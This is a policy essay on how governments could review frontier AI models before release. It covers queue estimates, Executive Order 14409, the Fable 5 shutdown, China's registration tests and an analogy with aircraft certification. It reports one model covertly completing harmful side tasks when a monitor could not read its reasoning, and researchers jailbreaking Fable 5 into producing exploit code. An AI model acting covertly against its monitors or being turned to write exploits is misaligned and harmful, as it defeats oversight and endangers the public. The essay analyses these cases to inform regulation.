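Suppose 12 people work full time on each review. With 40 releases a year, 30-day reviews would need about 40 staff and ten-month reviews about 400. At $300,000 a person, including overheads, the 30-day reviews would cost about $12 million a year and the ten-month reviews about $120 million. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also have to run the bill's transparency and auditing schemes.

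The staff estimate depends on how much work each review involves, which isn't the same as how long it lasts. A ten-month review that consisted mostly of waiting for the developer to answer questions might need no more labour than an intensive 30-day one.

These averages assume that the regulator keeps up. If it can finish 36 reviews a year but receives 40 applications, its backlog will grow by four models a year. The regulator also needs spare capacity for months like September. If every version had needed a 30-day review, a team sized for six reviews at a time would have had about ten under way by the end of that month.

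A long review also takes up much of a model's time at the frontier. If a developer finishes a better model every 66 days or so, as OpenAI recently has, a 14-day review takes about a fifth of the time in which a model is the company's best, and a 30-day review takes 45 percent. The company would finish four newer models during a ten-month review. For a developer that needs six months to produce a successor, a 30-day review takes only 17 percent of the model's time as the company's best.

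A regulator could therefore carry out a 30-day review of every flagship model with a fairly small staff. Governments could also afford ten-month reviews, but these would keep the public several generations behind the models developers had already built.

### The case for a gate before release

Proposals for pre-approval date from a period when developers released frontier models less often. When Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023, OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, nearly three years after GPT-3. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that a model's abilities can spread quickly to many people. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance. They also discussed licences for deploying or even developing frontier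 models.

The argument about spread is especially strong for open weights. A developer can't recall them, so reviewers have to find any dangerous ability before release. Very few of the 50 models counted above had open weights, so a strict pre-release review for those alone would create little work. But some of the most important open-weight models came from DeepSeek in China, which would not need an American regulator's permission to publish at home.

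Pre-approval also moves the job of producing evidence from the regulator to the developer, which can't sell a model until it has done the tests. Drug companies, for example, pay for large trials mainly because the FDA would otherwise refuse their applications. Without pre-approval, a regulator that suspects a model is dangerous has to build a case against it, often with less information than the developer has and after businesses have started to depend on the model.

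Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum requirements for experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They found several reasons why a simple version would suit frontier AI badly. Regulators would have trouble defining the product, nobody knows enough about the possible harms to assign them probabilities, and the harms may spread beyond the people who use the model. Responsibility is also divided among the many companies that build and deploy AI systems.

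They left open the possibility that approval could work, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems. Their concern about defining the product has since become more serious, because developers now release families of models and change the safeguards separately from the weights. But evaluators have much better tests of hacking than in 2024, so an approval requirement limited to hacking would be easier to run.

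### Deadlines, internal use and short-lived models

Some people who want more transparency from developers still think it is a mistake to tie safety requirements to releases. Launches are already complicated and rushed. If a safety assessment is the last thing delaying a launch, managers will press staff to finish it, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may then spend weeks preparing launch documents when they could be doing more useful work.

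Developers would be less tempted to submit a poor application if the regulator could refuse it. But some of the pressure would move to the regulator. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, it suggests that even an established agency makes worse decisions when it is short of time.

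A more basic problem is that a release gate does not address the risks of a model that staff are already using. It may make those risks worse, because a company facing a ten-month wait could keep using its best models internally while customers had much older ones. The company might also release fewer of them. Outsiders would then know less about what the most capable systems could do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules for this earlier stage. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. He also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A regulator could examine the model during that time, and the company would have less to gain from keeping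 it private. But compliance would be hard to check without access to the company's records, because outsiders can't see which model wrote a piece of research code.

An approval can also become outdated quickly. A new scaffold may make an approved model more capable, and developers may withdraw the model within months. On 23 November, less than five months after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI announced that it would retire them, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. From 15 December, Google will send all API requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out only on 10 November. If Argon had been approved, its customers could end up using a model that reviewers had hardly begun to examine.

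Some models stay in use for longer. On its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page, Google Cloud promises to support the model on its business platform for at least a year. A slow review would waste less effort on such models, though they usually don't raise the most serious concerns.

### Anthropic's delay and the pace of releases

Defenders of pre-approval can reply that companies don't have to release a new flagship every two months. If reviews took longer, developers would combine several improvements into one model and submit fewer models. If six developers each submitted one model a year and each review took ten months, an average of only five reviews would be under way at once.

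Anthropic provided some evidence for this on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

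Johnson reported the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei applies them to pretraining in his essay. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which pushed back some launches. It had also delayed full internal deployment of one model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. It is also moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

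OpenAI also delayed a release, postponing GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

These decisions show that leading developers can survive delays longer than a 30-day review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks and that its shares rose on the news. But Anthropic chose when to delay and could have changed its mind if a competitor had moved ahead. Amodei still considers a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A ten-month review would last seven times as long as Anthropic's delay and would apply to every model.

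It is also unclear how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips for post-training anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He estimates that keeping the 14-day wait as AI research became automated would do more, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks.

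Even a real slowdown of this size would not make drug-style reviews practical. If every developer added six weeks to an average gap of nine and a half weeks, releases would fall from 40 a year to about 25. With ten-month reviews, the queue would then hold about 20 models instead of 33. With 30-day reviews, it would fall from about three models to two, but three was already manageable.

A common rule would also delay domestic competitors, but not foreign ones, so legislators who want a longer review have to decide how much of their developers' lead over foreign competitors to give up.

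### Ways to shorten the queue

A regulator could reserve full reviews for models that do clearly better on dangerous tasks than any model it has already examined. If half of the 27 flagships released each year met this test, the regulator could spend 90 days on each and have about three reviews under way at a time, the same as with 40 reviews a year of 30 days each.

No one knows whether a model has made a jump in capability until someone tests it, and a single score may hide one. Anthropic (2026) reports that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 was less capable than Claude Opus 5 on most tests. But Haiku did better than both Opus 5 and the much larger Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biological test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the result didn't make it a greater danger overall. A screening test that used one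 combined score would have missed the result. The regulator should set a separate limit for each kind of danger.

Capability also doesn't fully predict misalignment. Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still act in ways the company did not intend. In one test, when the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 secretly completed a harmful side task 6 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Opus 5.5. Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try. A later small model might try more often, and a capability screen would not detect the change.

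Developers often release a large model and then smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and it cleared the smaller two partly by comparison. Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's higher thresholds for biological weapons or automated research, and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet had not reached them either. It assessed Haiku's biological abilities with automated tests alone, without the human experts and participants it uses for its most advanced models.

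A regulator could likewise review the strongest member of each family thoroughly and give the others a short check. If each flagship in the earlier table represents one family, this would reduce full reviews from 67 to 27 a year. The regulator would still need to check each member's safeguards, because they can differ within a family. Sonnet 5.5, for example, has narrower biological safeguards than Opus 5.5.

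The law would also have to define a model family by evidence, because developers choose the names. OpenAI released models called GPT-6 or GPT-6.1 from September to November, and it could use the same number for a much more capable model next year. A reasonable rule would let a new model share the reviewed model's approval for six months if it scored no higher than that model on any dangerous task and its safeguards were adequate for its own abilities.

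A regulator could examine each developer every quarter, whether or not it had released anything. With six developers, the regulator would conduct 24 reviews a year and know the dates in advance. The reviews could cover internal models as well as public ones. Safety staff would still have deadlines, but their managers would have less reason to rush them because a launch would not depend on finishing the review.

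A dangerous model could arrive just after a quarterly review. A model released at a random time would go unreviewed for six and a half weeks on average, and for up to 13. That might be acceptable if progress were gradual and each review required safeguards that would also be adequate for the models the developer expected to build in the next six months. It would be much less safe if AI research suddenly accelerated. Quarterly reviews therefore need a rule that brings the next one forward when a developer trains a model beyond the range that the last review covered.

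The law could treat a model as approved for release if the regulator has not objected within, say, 30 days. Under a similar rule in US drug law, a company may begin human trials 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency orders a hold. US merger law also has a waiting period, usually 30 days, which the authorities can extend by asking for more information.

If models were approved automatically when a time limit on review expired, developers would know the latest possible release date, and the regulator could not block a model by doing nothing. But an overloaded regulator would approve models without looking at them. If it could handle five reviews in a month and ten models arrived, as happened in September, half might reach the public unexamined. The time limit would also encourage a developer to submit a huge file late and answer questions slowly. To prevent this,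 the period could begin only when the application was complete and stop while the regulator waited for answers.

Deemed approval works best for hosted models, because the developer can still restrict access if a late review finds a problem. For open weights, the law should require the regulator's actual consent, since a regulator that finishes its review a week late can't undo the release.

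## Pre-release review in the United States and China

The United States and China both review some AI before the public can use it. The American review is officially voluntary and applies to models, while the Chinese review is compulsory and applies to services offered to the public.

### Executive Order 14409

The American system grew out of alarm at the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By May the White House had drafted an executive order with a 90-day review of models before release. According to The Next Web, President Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The outlet describes the draft's review as mandatory, but accounts of a leaked text differ on this.

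Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that would receive it early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

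This trigger depends on what a model can do, not on training compute or the developer's revenue. It is also narrow, because it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners. If a developer gave officials a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March, but the order does not limit how long they may have it before everyone else does.

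Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the day of the signing, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warned that the new institutions could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The disclaimer also applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Officials used one of those powers ten days later.

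### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June it received an export control directive that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

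The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, adds that the White House reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

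Anthropic disputed the grounds. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a product, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its analysis. But researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

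The government had also helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups. Their work took thousands of hours but did not prevent a shutdown three days after release. A regulator that approves models in advance would face the same problem, because outsiders will keep finding jailbreaks after the review ends.

Officials and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious this jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

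- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find the technique.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. A government could reach a different result by giving more weight to the risk that a foreign intelligence service would build on the technique. With a common scale, the two sides could at least have identified where they disagreed.

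On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In return, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports, Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back licence requirements if the company failed to do so or circumstances changed. Officials thus used a sanction against two models to obtain ongoing commitments from the company.

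### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article published soon afterwards, describes them as partners the government had approved. Government approval would mean that OpenAI did not have the final choice of partners, as it would if it had only told officials who they were.

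The general release came on 9 July, one day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI had accepted the delay as a short-term step towards a repeatable process, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

| Model | What happened | Length | Public grounds |
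|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Legal order; no access for anyone | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | National security; reportedly a jailbreak |
| Mythos 5 | Same order; some US organisations regained access first | 14 days for those organisations | Same, with reported concern about China |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request; selected partners only | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July | Concern about its capabilities; no published finding |

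Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could harm the company.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. Government agencies and companies send in the flaws they find, and the programme checks them, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the repairs. It does not review AI models. It mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would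 run it day to day.

Gold Eagle still affects how useful a pre-release review can be. If trusted partners use a new model to find 1,000 flaws in a 30-day head start and repair 900 of them, the delay removes most of those targets before criminals get the same tool. If they repair only 50, the public waits a month for very little benefit.

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework for reviewing models was ready but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House met large technology companies the next day.

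Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models. The exemption would spare many small developers, but it is risky because the best open models have recently been only months behind closed ones at hacking. An exempt model released next spring might be as dangerous as one that officials reviewed this autumn.

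The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The framework has evidently not ended all such sharing, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December on tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

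By December 2026 the public could use both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The later delays that developers have explained publicly, such as OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, were their own decisions. Axios reported that OpenAI then gave Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and kept the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. That sequence looks much like the one in the executive order. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for changes or only received a copy of the model.

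### The dispute over de facto licensing

Officials have said that there will be no "FDA for AI", and the order's text supports this. Developers don't apply for a licence, and no rule makes a model illegal until it is approved. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully create such a requirement unless an existing or new statute authorised it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

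Critics reply that the government has achieved most of the effects of licensing by other means. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now set the standards for new models and decide who gets them early and when the public may have them. The left-leaning think tank says no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. It also fears favouritism. With no public rules, it says, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a model from a company it disliked while letting a competitor release its own.

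This criticism comes from the right as well as from the president's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and hiring too few experts beforehand.

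"De facto licensing" describes June and early July 2026 fairly well, since two companies had their strongest models held back and each waited for officials before a general release. Whether the description still fits is harder to say, because the evidence since then is mostly secret. The argument about statutory authority also gives developers less protection than it first appears to. A court might well strike down a permit system based on the executive order, but officials used export control law against Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended after 18 days, before courts could settle whether the law allowed them.

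Many of the critics want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and object mainly to how officials make that decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

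*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) also objects that keeping the rules secret harms competition. The large companies have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that knows the threshold can plan its tests, safeguards and launch date around it. A newcomer may promise a model to customers before learning that the rules cover it. The reported exemption for cheaper open models is of little help to a company that can't read the definition. A coalition from the left and right has asked for the rules to be published.

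The government could publish which kinds of ability count, which official makes the decision and by when, and how to appeal, all without revealing the test questions. There are good reasons to keep those questions secret. A published set of hacking tests could teach attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on the risk that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or officials might need more than 30 days to find a problem. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

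### China's registration of AI services

China has had compulsory rules since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Measures exempt companies and research bodies that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

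A provider first tests its own service or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials examine the application and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national CAC, which reviews it again and adds approved services to a public list. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list can generally use a simpler local registration.

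A technical document from 2024, known as TC260-003, sets out the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. It names 31 risks, from content that undermines "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The main numerical tests are:

- **Training data:** people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
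- **Answers:** the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer.

A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be a very weak standard for instructions on making a pathogen. The document mentions malicious software and biological weapons as dangers that providers should watch, but it has no test of a model's capabilities in either area.

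The CAC listed 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025, plus 306 apps with the simpler registration. The main list grew by about 31 services a month over those ten months. Most of these services come from companies far behind the frontier.

The Measures set no deadline for a decision, and applicants commonly wait about three to six months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed at first without a clear reason, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, partly because it was waiting for the rules themselves.

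Updates get lighter treatment. TC260-003 requires a provider to have a procedure for repeating its own security assessment after an important update, but it doesn't precisely define "important". Separate rules on algorithms require providers to report changes to their filed information within ten working days. DeepSeek released at least four models or updated versions between March and November 2026, which would have been difficult if each had needed a new months-long review. Some of those releases may not have counted as public services, since a company can publish weights without running a chatbot.

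Chinese officials review the service, including its filters, user agreement and complaints procedure. A model is difficult to certify on its own because its behaviour depends on the software around it. The Chinese review avoids part of this difficulty because officials try out roughly what users will get.

### Speed, discretion and coverage

The American holds of 13 to 19 days were far shorter than a typical Chinese review, and all fell within the 30 days that the executive order allows. But officials were dealing with only two companies, and outsiders don't know how much testing they did. It is therefore unclear whether they could handle a month with as many releases as September 2026. China can process hundreds of services a year partly because running a standard list of questions takes little effort. A regulator could not assume it would get through as many if each test involved an agent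 spending 15 hours trying to break into a network.

Both countries give officials wide discretion. The United States keeps its standard secret. China publishes percentages, but the Hangzhou company still had to guess why it had failed. A legislature that wanted predictable decisions would therefore need to require written reasons for each refusal as well as a published threshold.

Neither system routinely covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. The American framework applies before a model is released to trusted partners, and the Chinese rules apply before a service is offered to the public. The export controls on Anthropic did affect internal use, because they barred the company's foreign employees from both models. But that restriction was based on nationality, and it left American engineers free to use Mythos 5 for any purpose.

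We also do not know whether either system has prevented serious harm. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic says no one had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The model may have been harmless, or officials may have acted before anyone misused it. Chinese registration provides even less information about catastrophic risk because its tests measure something else. The US government could make its record more useful, without revealing any test, by publishing how many models developers submitted, how many days officials kept each one, and how often the review led to a change in the model or its safeguards.

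## Aircraft certification of design, production and operation

Aviation regulators approve both products and firms. Before a US airline can carry passengers on a new kind of jet, the FAA has to approve the design, the factory, the individual aircraft and the airline, each under its own certificate. Dario Amodei has suggested the FAA as a model for regulating AI.

### The four certificates

eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* contains the rules for the first three. A type certificate covers a design, and any interested person may apply for one. The applicant submits drawings, test reports and calculations. The FAA must find that the design meets its published standards and that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. If a novel feature falls outside the standards, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The applicant must also fly an airliner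 for at least 150 hours to show that it is reliable, or 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine. Normally, nobody may change the aircraft between the applicant's own tests and the FAA's.

A production certificate covers the manufacture of an approved design. The applicant must hold the type certificate or a licence to use it, name a manager with authority over all production, and send the FAA a quality manual for approval. The manual explains how the company controls suppliers, audits itself and deals with faulty products that have left the factory. FAA staff may inspect the factory and its suppliers.

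An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, and the registered owner applies for it. An aircraft from a factory with a production certificate qualifies without further evidence, though the FAA may still inspect it. A manufacturer can also build aircraft for about six months with only a type certificate, but then the FAA must inspect each one. Approving the factory therefore saves the regulator from checking every product.

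An airline needs an operator certificate. To get one, it must show that it has suitable manuals, training, maintenance and managers, including a director of safety, and it usually makes demonstration flights without paying passengers. The FAA then lists the types of aircraft and flights the airline may operate.

| Certificate | Holder | What the holder shows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
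| Type | Designer | The design meets the standards | Until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or ends it |
| Production | Manufacturer | The factory reliably reproduces the design | Same |
| Airworthiness | Owner of the aircraft | This aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly | While the aircraft is on the US register and properly maintained, unless the FAA suspends or ends it |
| Operator | Airline | The company can fly and maintain its aircraft safely | Until the airline surrenders it or the FAA suspends or ends it |

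A company can sell its type certificate to another company, but it cannot transfer its production certificate, because that approval depends on how the company works.

Boeing's newest 737s illustrate the separate approvals for design and production. The FAA certified the design of the largest version, the 737-10, in October 2026 after nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026). Boeing has also set up a 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, after building all its 737s in Renton since 1970. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the FAA had added the 737 to Boeing's production certificate for Everett. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line.

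### Approving the design organisation

The European Union also approves the company that designs the aircraft. An applicant for a type certificate generally needs a design organisation approval from the EU's aviation safety agency, with simpler arrangements for some small aircraft. The company must show that it has qualified staff, clear responsibilities and a system for controlling its design work. Engineers who did not produce a design must check that it meets the rules, and the company must monitor whether its procedures work. Once approved, the company can approve minor design changes without asking the agency each time.

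The United States has no equivalent certificate for designers, but the FAA took a step toward one in April 2024 by extending its rules on safety management systems to companies that both design and manufacture aircraft. A safety management system is a formal process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, reducing them and checking whether the measures worked. The rule also covers designers that license other companies to build their aircraft, and it gave existing manufacturers about three years to comply.

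### A production fault under an approved design

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers in Renton opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets and did not complete the required paperwork. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the technicians assigned to such work was on duty. Because there was no record of the job, no quality inspector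 checked it. The plug then moved gradually upwards over successive flights until it came off.

The approved design was not at fault. The FAA (2024) described it as "safe to operate" and let the 171 grounded aircraft return to service once each had passed an inspection. The design was safe when workers followed it, but it may still have made a dangerous mistake too easy. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also recommended fitting existing aircraft with an improved design that would ensure the plug was fully closed.

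The last check before delivery did not catch the mistake either. The FAA did not let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX between 2019 and September 2025 (FAA, 2025), so it must have issued this aircraft's certificate itself. Interior panels hide the bolts, so an inspector looking at the finished cabin could not have seen that they were missing.

The NTSB also blamed the FAA's supervision of the factory. Boeing had repeatedly failed to keep proper records when workers removed parts, and FAA audits had not made it fix the problem. Boeing had a safety management system, but it was voluntary and had no formal FAA oversight, and the NTSB judged it inadequate. The 2024 rule makes such systems compulsory. That should help, though workers had not followed Boeing's written procedures for door plugs, which were already compulsory.

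### The cap on production

The FAA left the design approval in place but restricted the manufacturer. On 24 January 2024 it announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand 737 MAX production, which it limited to 38 aircraft a month. In February it ordered Boeing to write a comprehensive plan to improve safety, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

Boeing had planned to increase production much faster. Its schedule for suppliers called for 42 aircraft a month in February 2024 and 57.7 by October 2025, according to Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding*.

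American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase* reports that the FAA also fined Boeing just over $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. If Boeing receives $50 million for each aircraft, a cap that stops it from building four more a month delays $200 million of sales every month, more than 60 times the fine. The cap probably cost Boeing less at first, because problems in its factories kept 2024 output well below 38 a month. It mattered more as production recovered, since Boeing then had to satisfy FAA inspectors before it could raise output above the cap.

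The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 after reviewing the production lines, according to Fortune (2025). AviationPros describes this as lifting the cap, but Boeing still went through another FAA review before it began moving to 47 a month in May 2026. It has struggled to keep up that rate. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that in October 2026 Boeing still did not expect to stabilise production at 47 until 2027, and hoped to reach 52 in the second half of that year.

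A cap suits a production fault because it gives the manufacturer both time and a strong financial reason to fix the problem, while airlines keep flying the aircraft that have passed inspection.

### Applying the layers to AI

In AI, the model would correspond to the aircraft's design, and the developer's training and serving systems to the factory. The business that uses the model, such as a hospital or a bank, would correspond to the airline.

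A failure like the door plug's could plausibly occur in the serving systems. Suppose an engineer switches off a safety filter on one group of servers to fix a fault, does not record the change and forgets to switch the filter back on. The model's test results are still accurate, but some users now have a model without the filter. Retesting the approved version would not reveal this, but an inspector could find it by comparing what the servers are running with the developer's records of what they should be running.

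The comparison works less well for training. A factory makes thousands of aircraft from a finished design, whereas a training run produces the design itself. If someone corrupts the training data, every copy of the model has the same flaw, and tests of the finished model may miss it. The American system checks the company mainly at the factory, but in AI much of the work that needs checking happens before there is a design to approve. The European design organisation approval is therefore the better precedent for supervising training. An AI regulator could, for example, require researchers who did not train a model to check the evidence that it is safe.

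Copying a model also costs almost nothing, whereas each aircraft has to be built separately. A developer can confirm that two copies of the weights are identical by comparing a short code computed from each file, so certifying every copy would be pointless. The software around the weights, including filters and tools, does vary, and a regulator could check that each version on offer matches an approved configuration. If Boeing builds 38 flawed aircraft in a month, the FAA can ground all of them, but a flawed AI model could reach millions of people on its first day. Instead of capping production, a regulator could limit the number of customers or stop the developer from releasing new models.

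A developer can change a hosted model overnight, even after a hospital has tested it. The hospital may then find that the model has been replaced or its filters altered. An airline, by contrast, knows which version of an aircraft it has and usually decides when to modify it, and its pilots train for that version. Rules for deployers would therefore work much better if developers had to announce changes to hosted models in advance and keep the old version available while customers tested the new one.

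One company often fills all three roles. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude, runs it on servers and offers it to the public in its own app. Alaska Airlines is independent of Boeing and has its own reasons to reject a badly built aircraft. If the same company trains and deploys a model, no independent customer can reject it before it reaches the public. A single licence could cover all three roles, but the law should set out the duties of each role separately, because some companies perform only one. The publisher of an open-weight model may never run it for anyone else, and a cloud company may host a model it had no part in training.

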